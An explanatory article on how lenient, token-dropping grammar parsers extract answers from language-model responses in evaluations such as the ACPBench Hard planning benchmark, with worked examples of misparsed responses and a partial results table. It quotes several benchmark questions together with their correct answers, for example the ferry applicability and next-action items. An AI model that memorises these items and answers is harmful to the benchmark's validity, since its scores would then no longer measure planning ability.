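# Lenient grammar-based parsing of language-model responses in evaluations: what is discarded and how it changes measured accuracy

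## From a model's response to a score

An evaluation tests a language model on a fixed set of questions and reports its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. Some questions come with a list of options, while others are open-ended and the model answers in free text, often with an explanation. The full text the model produces for a question is its response. Before a response can be scored, a program called a parser has to find the answer in it and convert that answer into a form a computer can check.

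Models do not always answer in the format a question asks for. A strict parser rejects any response that departs from that format, while a lenient parser accepts departures, so a right answer in the wrong format can still count. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a lenient parser for *ACPBench Hard*, a set of 1,040 open-ended questions about planning. The parser uses a grammar, a set of rules that define which sequences of symbols count as a well-formed answer, and skips whatever the rules do not allow. They print the rules in full and acknowledge that the method can pick up the wrong part of a response.

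### Why open-ended answers need a parser

One question in ACPBench Hard describes a ferry at location l0 with car c2 on board. Nineteen other cars wait at l0 and l1, but none can board because the ferry carries only one car at a time. The model has to list every action possible in this state. The only two are `(debark c2 l0)`, which unloads the car, and `(sail l0 l1)`.

IBM's *ACPBench*, which ACPBench Hard extends, has a multiple-choice version of the task. In one question, the ferry is at l1 with car c0 on board, and the model chooses among unloading c7 at l0, sailing from l1 to l0, loading c1 at l0 and loading c2 at l0. Only sailing is possible. An evaluator can score this question without the model writing anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the evaluator computes the probability of each option and takes the most probable one as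 the model's answer. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of routing questions among several models, does this in a single pass per question by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters. The method is usually called log-likelihood scoring because evaluators record the probabilities as logarithms.

That method does not work for the open-ended version. With 20 cars and 2 locations, there are 40 ways to board a car, 40 ways to debark one and 2 ways to sail. A model could list any subset of these 82 actions, which makes 2^82 (about 5 × 10^24) candidate answers. Each subset can also appear in many orders and wordings, so the probability of the right answer is spread over many texts. The practical approach is to let the model write an answer and then read it.

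Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, use the term "Key Problem" for the general difficulty that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings match are the models being evaluated. Multiple choice avoids this problem by limiting the possible answers. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, give the ambiguity of parsing free text as one reason they chose multiple choice for their graduate-level mathematics questions.

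Multiple choice has drawbacks too. Kokel and colleagues wrote open-ended versions because a real planner has no shortlist of four actions to pick from. Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs, so even in multiple-choice evaluations, evaluators must then generate text and use a parser to extract the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) does this by choice, arguing that probabilities over options do not test what a model actually writes.

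### The steps in order

Kokel and colleagues ran their benchmark on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for testing models. The harness's guide, *Concepts & Architecture*, describes the steps from question to result, and most evaluations of free text follow similar steps.

The evaluator first writes a prompt, which in ACPBench Hard contains the question, an instruction about the answer's format, and two worked examples in that format from outside the test set. The model then generates its response one word piece at a time. Kokel and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model takes the most probable piece at each step and the results are repeatable.

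A response ends when the model produces an end marker, when a stop string appears, or when the response reaches a length limit. A stop string is a piece of text at which the harness cuts the response. Those in ACPBench Hard include "Q:" and a blank line, and they keep a model from continuing the pattern of the worked examples by inventing another question. The length limit was 1,000 tokens for most models and 4,000 for two whose reasoning ran longer. Nothing after the cut reaches the parser, so cutting at a blank line is risky because a model that explains itself first may well leave one just before its answer.

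Next, the parser extracts the answer from the response. Many benchmarks use a regular expression, a search pattern such as the words "The answer is" followed by a number, which is an example from the harness's page on *Filters*. ACPBench Hard uses its grammar. If the parser returns no answer, the response is unparsed. Some evaluations then try a fallback, a looser rule that runs only when a stricter one has found nothing.

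Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the score. The harness's *Scoring & Metrics* page describes an exact-match comparison that can ignore letter case, punctuation or any listed pattern. If the list includes commas and dollar signs, "$1,000" and "1000" count as the same answer.

A program called the validator then decides whether the answer is correct, using only what the parser extracted. For the ferry question, it compares the extracted actions with a stored list and gives 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a response that names only `(sail l0 l1)` scores 0. Other tasks in the benchmark have many right answers and need more complex checks. If the task is to shorten a plan, the validator checks that the new sequence is a proper subsequence of the old one and still reaches the goal. If the task is to name a fact that can never become true, the validator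 may have to run a planning program to find out whether some sequence of actions makes it true.

Each of the eight tasks in ACPBench Hard has 130 questions, ten from each of 13 planning domains. Each question is scored zero or one, and the last step is to average the 130 scores to get the accuracy on the task.

### Grammars, token dropping and repair

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) write a formal grammar as (V, Σ, R, S) in *The Format Tax*. Σ is the set of terminal symbols, which appear in the text itself. V is the set of non-terminal symbols, which stand for larger structures. R is the set of rules for expanding those structures, and S is the symbol from which every expansion starts. A text is well-formed if the rules can produce it from S.

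For the ferry question, the terminals are brackets, names and spaces. One rule expands an action into an opening bracket, one or more names with spaces between them, and a closing bracket. Another expands a list into any number of actions, and the list is the start symbol. Each bracket or name that the parser reads is a token. (Writers on language models also use "token" for the word pieces a model generates. The two seldom coincide.)

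Suppose a model responds, "The ferry is full, so the possible actions are (debark c2 l0) and (sail l0 l1)." A strict parser rejects this at the first word because a list of actions has to begin with a bracket. A lenient parser like the one in ACPBench Hard uses token dropping, which means it skips any token the grammar does not allow at that point. It skips the opening words, reads the first action, skips "and", and reads the second action. The validator receives both actions and gives the response a score of 1.

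A parser can also be lenient by repairing a malformed answer, adding or changing tokens to make it well-formed. If a response ends `(debark c2 l0) (sail l0 l1`, with the last bracket missing, dropping tokens cannot complete the second action, but a repairing parser can add the bracket. Unlike token dropping, repair can put something into the answer that the model never wrote.

### Four outcomes

A response's intended answer is the one a careful human reader would take to be the model's final answer. A response may have none. Comparing the intended answer with the score gives four possibilities.

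| | Scored right | Scored wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended answer right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Intended answer wrong or absent** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

*Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) gives real cases of false rejection. One arithmetic problem was to find how many hash browns 96 potatoes will make if 6 potatoes make 36. The model correctly answered that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", but the evaluation extracted 96 because its rule was to take the last number in the response. A false rejection can also come from an unparsed response. Another model wrote that most of the Earth's fresh water is in ice, which was the right option, but it repeated the sentence until it reached its length limit and never gave the letter.

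The same kind of misreading can also cause false acceptances. In a biology question from the same paper, the model chose option B and then quoted the option's text, which begins "A paramecium". The rule took the last stand-alone capital letter, so it extracted A. If the answer key had been A, the model's wrong answer would have been scored as right. Such cases are harder to notice because evaluators tend to look for errors among the responses that failed.

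### Ability alone, or ability together with format

How lenient a parser should be depends on what the score is for. If other software will consume the model's output, following the format is part of the task. Lee and colleagues note that programs which call a model expect parseable text and cannot recover from malformed output. Two correct ferry actions in an unreadable layout are as useless to such a program as two wrong ones. The common convention of counting a format failure as an incorrect answer fits this view. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes this convention, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* follows it, keeping parse failures in the total. Leaving them out would inflate the score of any model whose unreadable responses fall mostly on hard questions.

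A missing bracket is not evidence that a model cannot work out which actions are possible, so a study of reasoning does not need to count it as a failure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% used structured response formats such as JSON for at least some questions, and that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. It advises benchmark designers to assess how format constraints affect performance, test format-following separately, and validate any automatic parsing.

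Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether a program or a language model scores the responses. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, scored models on 200 reasoning tasks, 167 of them with a program that looked for a line beginning "ANSWER:". A small model, Qwen3.5 4B, scored 0 out of 200. Strozzi attributes this to format, since spot checks found correct reasoning. The model passed about 85% of the tasks when another language model judged its answers, but those answers came from a new run. The ANSWER-line rule also cannot by itself explain failures on the 33 tasks it did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides better evidence because Strozzi re-judged the same responses. Its pass rate rose by 17 points in one condition and 18.5 in the other, and a judge model from a different company gave nearly the same final rates.

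In other evaluations, the format hardly matters. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) re-scored grid answers to puzzles after accepting stray brackets, commas and slashes, and the overall results changed little. An evaluator cannot know in advance whether format will matter, so it is sensible to measure its effect. The harness can apply a strict and a flexible extraction rule to the same responses and report a score for each. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, tracks the fraction of format failures separately from task errors, and *QVAC Genesis III* reports a "Valid Answer Rate" for how often a response contains one unambiguous choice.

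ACPBench Hard fits neither aim neatly. It is meant to test whether models could be reliable components of planning software, which seems to favour a strict parser, but it uses a lenient one. That choice makes sense if the same parser would pass the model's output to the planner in practice, in which case the score measures the model and parser together.

Lenient parsing also cannot undo every effect of asking for a format. Lee and colleagues compared free responses with responses in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and tried to score the reasoning regardless of layout. Merely asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models they tested, by between 0.9 and 6.6 points. Three recent closed models showed no average loss. Where accuracy fell, the models reasoned worse while trying to comply with the format, so a more lenient parser could not recover the correct answers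 they failed to reach.

### Reading a response and constraining it

A grammar can also act while the model is still writing. In constrained decoding, the program that runs the model blocks, at each step, every word piece that would break the grammar, and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p_G(next piece) ∝ p(next piece) × 1[the piece is valid under G]

The last factor is 1 for a permitted piece and 0 for any other. Suppose a model has written `(debark c2` and a space, and assigns probability 0.5 to a comma, 0.3 to `l0` and 0.2 to `l1`. The ferry grammar allows no comma inside an action, so the comma's probability drops to 0 and the probabilities of the two locations rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If generation finishes, the output will be well-formed, but it may still be wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing an XML grammar cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics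 by 59.4 points.

A lenient parser may use the same grammar as constrained decoding, but it lets the model explain its answer and discards the explanation afterwards. Hammal and colleagues combine the two approaches by letting the model reason freely and then forcing the response to end in a fixed template such as "The answer is: 576", which a simple pattern can match. Constrained decoding requires control over generation, which some commercial services offer only for JSON, while a parser needs only the response text. If evaluators find a fault in the parser's grammar, they can fix it and parse the stored responses again, but correcting a decoding grammar means rerunning the model.

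## How a grammar that drops tokens reads a response

A parser that drops tokens works like an ordinary parser, except that it discards a token that would cause an error and continues parsing instead of stopping.

### The algorithm

The parser first splits the response into tokens. The grammar gives a pattern for each kind of token, such as an opening bracket or a name, and the parser moves along the text, cutting off one matching piece at a time. The action `(sail l0 l1)` yields seven tokens, because each of the two spaces is a token. The parser discards any character that matches no pattern, such as a full stop in the ferry grammar.

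The parser then reads the tokens from left to right and keeps track of its position in the rules. This position, called its state, determines which kinds of token can come next. Just after an opening bracket, the ferry grammar allows only a name. After a name, it allows either a space, which leads to another name, or the closing bracket. Lark, a Python parsing library, can return the set of tokens allowed in the parser's current state.

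```
tokens = split(response)
state  = start of the grammar

for each token in tokens:
    if token is in allowed(state):
        state = advance(state, token)    # keep the token
    else:
        do nothing                       # drop it; the state stays the same

if the grammar lets the answer end in this state:
    return the kept tokens as the answer
else:
    return no answer
```

When the parser drops a token, its state doesn't change, so it tests the next token against the same set of allowed tokens. Once it accepts a token, it never goes back to check whether dropping that token would have led to a better reading. The method is fast because it reads the response only once, but one badly placed token can affect how the parser reads everything after it.

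Lark marks the end of the text with an end token, which the grammar allows only where an answer can be complete. If the text ends in the middle of an answer, the parser can't accept this token. To avoid trying it forever, the parser stops with an error if it is still in the same unfinished state on the second attempt (Shinan, 2017, *lalr_parser.py*). A program built on Lark therefore has to add the missing tokens itself or treat the response as unparsed. Kokel and colleagues do not say which their parser does.

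### Skipping and inserting in Lark

When Lark meets a token that does not fit, it can pass the problem to an error handler, a function that the programmer writes. Lark's *Error handling using an interactive parser* demonstrates this on a badly punctuated list of numbers:

```
[0 1, 2,, 3,,, 4, 5 6 ]
```

The list should have exactly one comma between neighbouring numbers. The handler in the example skips an unexpected comma. If it gets an unexpected number, it inserts a comma and tries the number again. For any other unexpected token, it returns "false" and the parse fails. On this input, the handler skips three commas and inserts two, and the program prints all seven numbers from 0 to 6.

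A programmer can use the skipping rule without the inserting rule, so that the handler only drops tokens that do not fit. After 0, the grammar allows a comma or the closing bracket, so the parser would drop the 1. It would drop the 6 for the same reason and return the list 0, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list is well-formed, and nothing in it shows that two numbers are missing.

The handler in the documentation skips only the tokens it lists. A handler that drops everything that causes an error is even shorter, since it only has to return "true". According to Shinan's code, Lark then resumes after the offending token. If the problem is a character that matches no pattern, Lark moves forward one character and tries again.

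### What ACPBench Hard asks for

Each of the 13 planning domains in ACPBench Hard is a small world, such as a ferry or a delivery network of trucks and airplanes, with its own objects and actions. IBM lists 11 of them as classical planning domains, and the other two are ALFWorld and a new domain called Swap.

Kokel and colleagues generated the questions from descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. Facts and actions in PDDL are both words in brackets. `(at c3 l1)` is the fact that car c3 is at location l1, and `(board c3 l1)` is the action of loading it there. Templates turn each description into English, but the question still lists the bracketed forms, such as `(board ?car ?loc)`, where the question marks show what to fill in. One grammar can serve all 13 domains because they all use this notation.

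| Task | What the model has to give | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action possible now | List of actions |
| Progression | The facts an action makes true, and those it makes false | Two lists of facts |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | One fact, or None |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible | One action, or None |
| Validation | The first impossible action in a sequence | Its position, counting from zero |
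| Justification | A plan with one or two needless actions removed | List of actions |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true at some point in every plan | One fact, or None |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | One action |

Kokel and colleagues added the next-action task for this version. The other seven are open-ended forms of tasks from the original ACPBench. IBM has published the evaluation scripts and a development set of 40 examples per task, so anyone who changes the grammar can test the change.

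### The grammar, rule by rule

The grammar that Kokel and colleagues print starts with seven kinds of token:

| Token | What it matches |
|---|---|
| NAME | A letter, then any number of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores |
| WS | One space or one line break |
| LPAR and RPAR | An opening and a closing round bracket |
| LSPAR and RSPAR | An opening and a closing square bracket |
| COMMA | A comma |

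The pattern for a NAME covers `board`, `c3` and `at-ferry`, but it also covers "the", "because" and nearly every other English word.

```
action_name: LPAR NAME (WS NAME)* RPAR
```

This rule matches an action whose names are separated by exactly one space or line break. The star means "any number, including zero". Facts have the same shape, so the rule matches them too, despite its name. It does not check whether the names make sense, so it accepts `(board c3 l1)` but also `(board c3)`, which lacks a location, and `(see above)`. The validator has to reject answers like the last two.

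```
action_none: "None"
act: action_name | action_none
```

The first line defines the answer None, for questions where no suitable fact or action exists. The second defines a single answer as either an action or None. The word "None" also matches the pattern for a NAME, so the program that splits the text needs a way to distinguish None from a NAME.

```
action_list: (action_name WS?)*
```

A list is any number of actions, each optionally followed by a space or line break. The rule doesn't include commas, so if a model separates its actions with them, the parser drops the commas and reads the list correctly. The star again allows zero actions, so a response such as "I cannot tell" parses as an empty list, and only the validator can mark it wrong.

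```
prog_list: action_name* (COMMA action_name)*
```

This rule is for the progression task, and it does allow commas between facts. The whole answer consists of two such lists, each in square brackets:

```
progression_list: LSPAR prog_list RSPAR LSPAR prog_list RSPAR
```

In one progression question, the ferry is at l1 and unloads car c2. This makes two facts true and one false, which a model could write as `[(empty-ferry), (at c2 l1)] [(on c2)]`. Only the order of the lists shows which facts became true and which became false. The grammar doesn't allow spaces after the comma or between the lists, so a strict parser with the same rules would reject this well-formatted answer. Dropping tokens therefore compensates for a gap in the grammar as well as for badly formatted responses.

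```
index: /[0-9]+[0-9]*/
```

An index is one or more digits. (The second half of the pattern adds nothing to the first.)

Each task uses one of these rules as its start symbol. Kokel and colleagues name `progression_list` for progression, `action_list` for justification and `index` for validation. Judging by the form of the answers, applicability also needs `action_list`, and the other four tasks need `act`.

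The grammar's notation looks like Lark's, although the paper does not name a parsing library. Lark's *Grammar Reference* recommends declaring that the parser should ignore spaces everywhere, rather than writing them into the rules. Lark's fast parsing method looks only one token ahead, and spaces in the rules make it harder to predict what comes next. The ACPBench Hard grammar writes spaces into its rules. If a response has a stray space before a closing bracket, the parser can then accept only another name, so it drops the bracket.

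### Reading one untidy response

In one of the next-action questions, an empty ferry is at l1 with cars c2 and c3, and cars c0, c1 and c4 are at l0. The goal is to move c0 to l1 and c3 to l0, leaving the other cars where they are. The shortest plan takes six actions: load c3, sail to l0, unload c3, load c0, sail back to l1 and unload c0. The right answer is therefore `(board c3 l1)`. Sailing to l0 with an empty ferry is wrong because the goal would still be six actions away.

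Suppose a model gives this response:

```
Car c3 has to go to l0, so load it first: **(board c3, l1)**.
```

The answer is right, but it comes after an explanation, has asterisks around it for bold type and contains a comma that PDDL does not use. With `act` as the start symbol, the parser reads it as follows.

| Text | Allowed at this point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Car c3 has to go to l0, so load it first: **` | `(` or None | Drops everything |
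| `(` | `(` or None | Accepts |
| `board` | Name | Accepts |
| space | Space or `)` | Accepts |
| `c3` | Name | Accepts |
| `,` | Space or `)` | Drops |
| space | Space or `)` | Accepts |
| `l1` | Name | Accepts |
| `)` | Space or `)` | Accepts; the action is complete |
| `**.` | End of text | Drops everything |

The parser keeps seven of the response's 31 tokens. It discards the rest, along with six characters that match no pattern: the colon, the asterisks and the full stop. The remaining text is `(board c3 l1)`, which matches one of the validator's stored correct answers.

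The explanation mentions c3 and l0, which both match the pattern for a name. The parser drops them because an answer cannot start with a name, so the opening bracket separates the answer from the prose. This works as long as the explanation contains no brackets.

A regular expression for "a bracket, then names with single spaces between them, then a bracket" would find no match in this response because of the comma after c3. The evaluator could extend the pattern to allow commas, but would have to anticipate each such variation. Token dropping handles the comma without a special rule.

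### Skipping as few tokens as possible

The algorithm above is greedy. It accepts a token whenever it can, without considering what comes later. Another approach is to find the reading that skips the fewest tokens. Lavie and Tomita (1993), in *GLR*, did this for transcribed speech, which is full of repetitions, false starts and "um". They define the task as finding the largest subset of the words in a sentence S that, kept in order, forms a sentence of a grammar G.

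Their small example grammar shows why this can matter:

```
S  → NP VP
NP → det n  |  n  |  NP PP
VP → v NP
PP → p NP
```

A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase is a noun with or without a determiner such as "the", and a prepositional phrase may follow it. Suppose someone says "dogs with chase cats", abandoning a description of the dogs after "with". A greedy parser accepts "dogs" and "with". The grammar requires a noun phrase after a preposition, so the parser drops "chase" and accepts "cats". It then reaches the end of the text without a verb, so the parse fails. Skipping only "with" would have given "dogs chase cats".

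Trying every subset of the words would guarantee the best reading, but a 30-word sentence has more than a billion subsets. Lavie and Tomita's parser instead stores the states it has already passed through. It can attach a new word to the current state or to any earlier state that allows it, and attaching the word to an earlier state skips the words in between. If two readings produce the same kind of phrase over the same stretch of text, the parser keeps the one that skipped fewer words.

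The number of readings can still grow exponentially, so Lavie and Tomita limit how many states a new word can attach to, trying the most recent ones first. The parser skips nothing when the limit is zero, and with a limit of five it took two to three times as long as a parser without skipping. The limit can make the parser miss the largest subset, although they report that it worked well in practice.

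They tested the parser on 100 sentences transcribed from conversations about registering for a conference. The original parser could not read any of them. The new one returned a result for 99, and when Lavie and Tomita checked these by hand, they judged 77 to be good or close and 22 to be bad. They also tried 117 written sentences without the noise of speech:

| | Original parser | With skipping |
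|---|---|---|
| Sentences parsed | 71 | 114 |
| Good or close | 61 | 82 |
| Bad | 10 | 32 |

Skipping produced 43 more parses, of which 21 were good or close and 22 were bad. The share of bad results among the sentences parsed doubled from 14% to 28%. Lavie and Tomita conclude that a successful parse no longer indicates a good one, because the parser succeeds on almost anything. The same applies to ACPBench Hard, for which Kokel and colleagues report negligible parsing errors for nearly every model. The low error rate shows that the parser usually found something that fitted the grammar, but not whether it was the intended answer.

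Skipping as few tokens as possible suits speech because most of the words belong to the message. In a model's response, most of the words may be explanation. Consider "(board c3 l1) is better than (board c2 l1)", with `act` as the start symbol. A greedy parser returns the first action, which is correct. A parser that skips as little as possible can do "better" by dropping only the two brackets in the middle, which leaves one long action:

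```
(board c3 l1 is better than board c2 l1)
```

This reading fits the grammar because a NAME can be any word, and it skips only two tokens. A parser that minimises skipping would therefore need stricter rules about names or a different way of ranking readings. Lavie and Tomita's ranking considered skipped words but also penalised readings that broke the input into several sentences.

Error-correcting parsers extend minimal skipping by counting insertions and replacements as well as deletions. They search for the well-formed text that can be reached with the fewest changes.

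### Describing only the part that matters

The ACPBench Hard grammar has rules for answers but none for the explanations around them. A grammar that covers only the relevant parts of a text is called an island grammar. The parts it describes are called islands, and the rest is called water. Programmers use island grammars when they need a few constructs from a long text and don't need to check the rest.

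Token dropping leaves the water out of the grammar altogether. An evaluator could also write it in:

```
response: (action_name | water)*
water: any single token
```

If the parser chooses an action over water wherever both are possible, it finds every complete action and skips the rest. Unlike the token-dropping parser, it allows water only between islands. In the untidy response above, the comma would prevent `(board c3, l1)` from being an island, so the parser would treat it all as water and lose the correct answer. But it would also treat a bracketed remark containing punctuation, such as "(c2 can stay, of course)", as water, whereas a token-dropping parser would drop the comma and return the remark as an action.

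Compilers often recover from errors in a similar way. East Carolina University's *Panic-Mode Error Recovery* describes a version where the programmer marks recovery points in the grammar. When a token does not fit, the parser backs out of the rule it was reading until it reaches a recovery point, then discards tokens until normal parsing can resume. If the ferry grammar had a recovery point at each closing bracket, the parser would discard the whole action containing a stray comma but could still read the next action. A token-dropping parser instead keeps the half-read action and tries to complete it with later tokens.

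An evaluator who wants only a little leniency can specify in the grammar what the parser should ignore. In Lark, one line ignores all commas and another ignores all asterisks. The parser would then accept `(board c3, l1)` in bold type, but a sentence of explanation would still cause an error. This suits models known to reply with the answer alone and vary only in punctuation.

### Which words count as names

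The NAME pattern accepts any word, which lets one grammar cover all 13 domains. A stricter grammar could list the names that are possible in each question. The information is available, because every question in ACPBench Hard comes with a PDDL file that lists its objects, and another that defines its actions and the type of object each one takes. For the question with five cars, a stricter rule might be:

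```
board: "(board" WS CAR WS LOCATION ")"
CAR: "c0" | "c1" | "c2" | "c3" | "c4"
LOCATION: "l0" | "l1"
```

With such rules, "(see above)" could never be parsed as an action, but the parser would also discard some of the mistakes the benchmark is supposed to detect. In the applicability question with 20 cars, numbered c0 to c19, the right answer is `(debark c2 l0)` and `(sail l0 l1)`. Suppose a model gives both and adds `(board c25 l0)`, which names a car that does not exist. Under the printed grammar, the parser extracts all three actions, and the validator gives a score of 0 because the sets differ. An island parser that accepted only the real cars would discard the third action as water, and the response would score 1.

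Kokel and colleagues consider made-up actions arguably worse than missing ones, because a planner that relies on them can produce plans that do not work. They found four applicability responses that caused parsing errors because Llama 3.1 8B made up objects that did not follow the naming convention in the question. Most invented names, though, would look like ordinary ones and would reach the validator.

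A compromise is to restrict only the first word in the brackets, so that an action has to begin with `board`, `debark` or `sail` but can continue with any names. Take the response "The ferry is empty (see above), so (board c3 l1)". The printed grammar yields `(see above)`. With the restricted first word, the parser accepts the first opening bracket, drops everything up to `board`, including the second opening bracket, then reads the rest of the action and returns `(board c3 l1)`. An invented car such as c25 would still reach the validator. The method can fail if the explanation uses "board" as an ordinary verb after an opening bracket. The evaluator also has to supply the action and fact names for each domain, but the PDDL files already list them, so a program could generate the rules.

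## What the grammar discards and what it wrongly keeps

A parser that drops tokens can misread a response and still return a well-formed answer, so nothing alerts the evaluator. The examples below are invented responses, traced by hand using the grammar that Kokel and colleagues print and their rule of discarding any token that does not fit. IBM's published scripts may also clean up a response before or after parsing, so running them could give different results for some examples.

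### Right answers that the parser spoils

The next-action question about the empty ferry at l1 has one right answer, `(board c3 l1)`. Suppose a model responds:

```
(Note that the ferry is empty) The next action is (board c3 l1).
```

The opening remark fits the grammar's rule for an action, so the parser returns `(Note that the ferry is empty)` and drops everything after it. That is not a valid action, so the validator gives a score of 0. In the applicability task, where the answer is a list, the parser would add a remark like this as an extra action, and the response would fail because its set of actions would differ from the correct set.

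A model may also write actions as function calls, such as `board(c3, l1)`. At the start, the parser can accept only an opening bracket or None, so it drops `board`. It then accepts the bracket and `c3`, drops the comma, accepts the rest and returns `(c3 l1)`. A second name has to follow a space, so if the model leaves out the space after the comma, the parser drops `l1` as well and returns `(c3)`.

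A single stray space can do as much damage in a list. This response gives both right actions for the ferry at l0 with c2 on board:

```
(debark c2 l0 ) (sail l0 l1)
```

The stray space after the first `l0` makes the parser drop the closing bracket, the next space and the next opening bracket, then read `sail` as another word in the first action. This merges the two actions into one, `(debark c2 l0 sail l0 l1)`, which matches nothing.

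The progression task expects the facts that become true in the first list. When the ferry unloads c2 at l1, a model might instead put the negative effects first and label both lists:

```
Negative effects: [(on c2)] Positive effects: [(empty-ferry), (at c2 l1)]
```

A human reader would understand this response. The parser drops the labels as it skips ahead to a square bracket, and the validator then compares `(on c2)` with the facts that become true. The response scores 0 although every fact in it is right.

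The rule for these lists also allows facts without commas at the beginning, but once the parser has read a comma, every later fact must have one before it. In the classic blocks domain, stacking block b1 on block b2 makes three facts true, which a model could write as `[(on b1 b2), (clear b1) and (handempty)]`. After `(clear b1)`, the parser can accept only a comma or the closing square bracket, so it drops `(handempty)`. With a comma before "and", it would have kept all three facts.

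In the justification task, one question gives a 13-action plan that ends by loading car c1 at l1 and unloading it again. A good response might begin "Remove (board c1 l1) (debark c1 l1)" and continue on the same line with the 11 remaining actions. The parser drops "Remove" and returns 13 actions, starting with the two that the model removed. The response fails because a shortened plan must have fewer than 13 actions. The same happens whenever a model quotes the actions it removes before giving the shortened plan.

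The validation task asks for a number, and the parser takes the first one it finds. In one question the right answer is 4, counting from zero. The parser reads "The 5th action fails, so the index is 4" as 5, and "After action 3 the car is already on board, so action 4 fails" as 3. It could also read the 2 in a name such as `c2` if it splits the text using only the pattern for numbers.

### Wrong answers that come out right

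Suppose a model answers the applicability question about the full ferry in the wrong belief that the ferry cannot sail with a car on board:

```
only (debark c2 l0) applies; (sail l0 l1) is impossible
```

The parser drops "only", reads the first action, drops "applies", reads the second action, and drops "is impossible". It returns the correct pair, and the response scores 1. This is a false acceptance, because the model's answer included only the first action and ruled out the second.

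The word None can have the same effect. In one reachability question, c2 is on the ferry, four other cars are waiting, and the right answer is None because every fact can become true at some point. A model could respond, "None of the other cars can board while c2 is on the ferry, so (on c3) can never hold." This is wrong because c3 can board after c2 leaves. But if the parser recognises the opening None as an answer, it stops there and the validator gives the response a score of 1.

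The reverse case, in which a correct answer is marked wrong, is just as easy to construct. If the right answer is None and a model writes "none (every fact is reachable)", the printed rule does not match the lower-case word. The parser drops the word and returns the remark in brackets, so the response scores 0.

How the parser treats the word None matters because it makes up a large share of the correct answers on the action reachability task. Kokel and colleagues report that None accounted for all eight of o1 mini's correct answers on this task and nine of o1-preview's 16.

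### What the dropped words carry

Words such as "impossible", "remove", "after" and "negative effects" change how the actions and facts next to them should be read, but the grammar has no rule for them. When these words appear outside brackets, the parser drops them with the rest of the prose and keeps the actions they qualified, as if the model had simply asserted those actions.

The parser discards conditions in the same way. A model might list both right actions for the ferry and add, "After debarking, (board c2 l0) would also be possible." This is true, but the parser adds a third action to the answer, so the response fails. A more thorough model that marked each of the 82 candidate actions as possible or impossible would do worse, because the parser would return all 82.

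For a list, such errors mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. A wrong answer is accepted only if the actions the parser keeps exactly match the right set, which is unlikely. On the next-action task, a misread response can more easily be scored as right, because one right action is enough. Kokel and colleagues calculated that a random choice among the possible actions would be right 3% of the time in the ALFWorld domain, 49% in visitall, and about 24% on average over the 13 domains, with the first two being the lowest and highest rates. If the parser picks up some other possible action from the explanation, the response therefore still has a fair chance of scoring 1.

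### Few errors from a parser that seldom reports one

Kokel and colleagues call parsing errors "typically negligible". The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B on the applicability task, with nine errors in 130 responses. Four of those responses contained invented objects, and in the other five the model repeated the same actions until it ran out of context. The model scored 0 on this task, so the validator marked the remaining 121 responses wrong even though they parsed.

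None of the misreadings above would add to the error count. Under the printed grammar, a parser that drops tokens fails only if the text ends before an answer is complete, and some of the rules make that very rare:

| Rule | Tasks | When the parser returns no answer |
|---|---|---|
| `action_list` | Applicability, justification | The text ends inside an open bracket |
| `act` | Next action, landmarks, reachability, action reachability | The text contains neither None nor anything that can pass for a complete action |
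| `index` | Validation | The text contains no number |
| `progression_list` | Progression | The text does not contain two lists in square brackets |

The first row is the most permissive because an empty list is valid. A refusal, or an explanation that stops before reaching any action, therefore scores 0, the same as a considered but wrong answer.

The nine reported errors are consistent with this. A model that repeats actions until it hits a limit will often stop in the middle of one. An invented name can also leave a bracket open, but only in certain positions. In `(sail l0 1)`, `1` is not a valid name because names must start with a letter. The parser drops the `1` and then the closing bracket, because it still needs a name. The parse fails if the text ends there, but if `(debark c2 l0)` follows, the parser merges the two actions without reporting an error.

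Kokel and colleagues are more cautious in their paper's limitations section than their error count suggests. They say that their lenient evaluation reads only the first answer in a response, and that it may capture "a wrong part of the answer" when there are several. They relied on models not giving conflicting answers, but acknowledge that models sometimes do.

Both statements need qualification. The printed rules stop at the first answer when the task asks for one action, fact or number, but a list of actions has no end marker, so the parser keeps collecting until the text ends. One right answer and one remark in brackets are enough to cause the problem.

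### Scores that are hard to explain

Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. Their scores are useful here mainly as a case study in what a leniently parsed result can and cannot reveal. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them in per cent, with the two tasks that ask for a list of actions first:

| Model | Applicability | Justification | Next action | Landmarks | Reachability | Action reachability | Validation | Progression |
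|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 22 | 25 | 6 | 33 | 0 | 13 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 54 | 55 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 62 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 65 | 47 | 12 | 32 | 5 | 56 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 1 | 53 | 77 |
| o1 mini | 38 | 44 | 64 | 38 | 60 | 6 | 78 | 70 |
| o1-preview | 44 | 46 | 80 | 56 | 66 | 12 | 26 | 89 |
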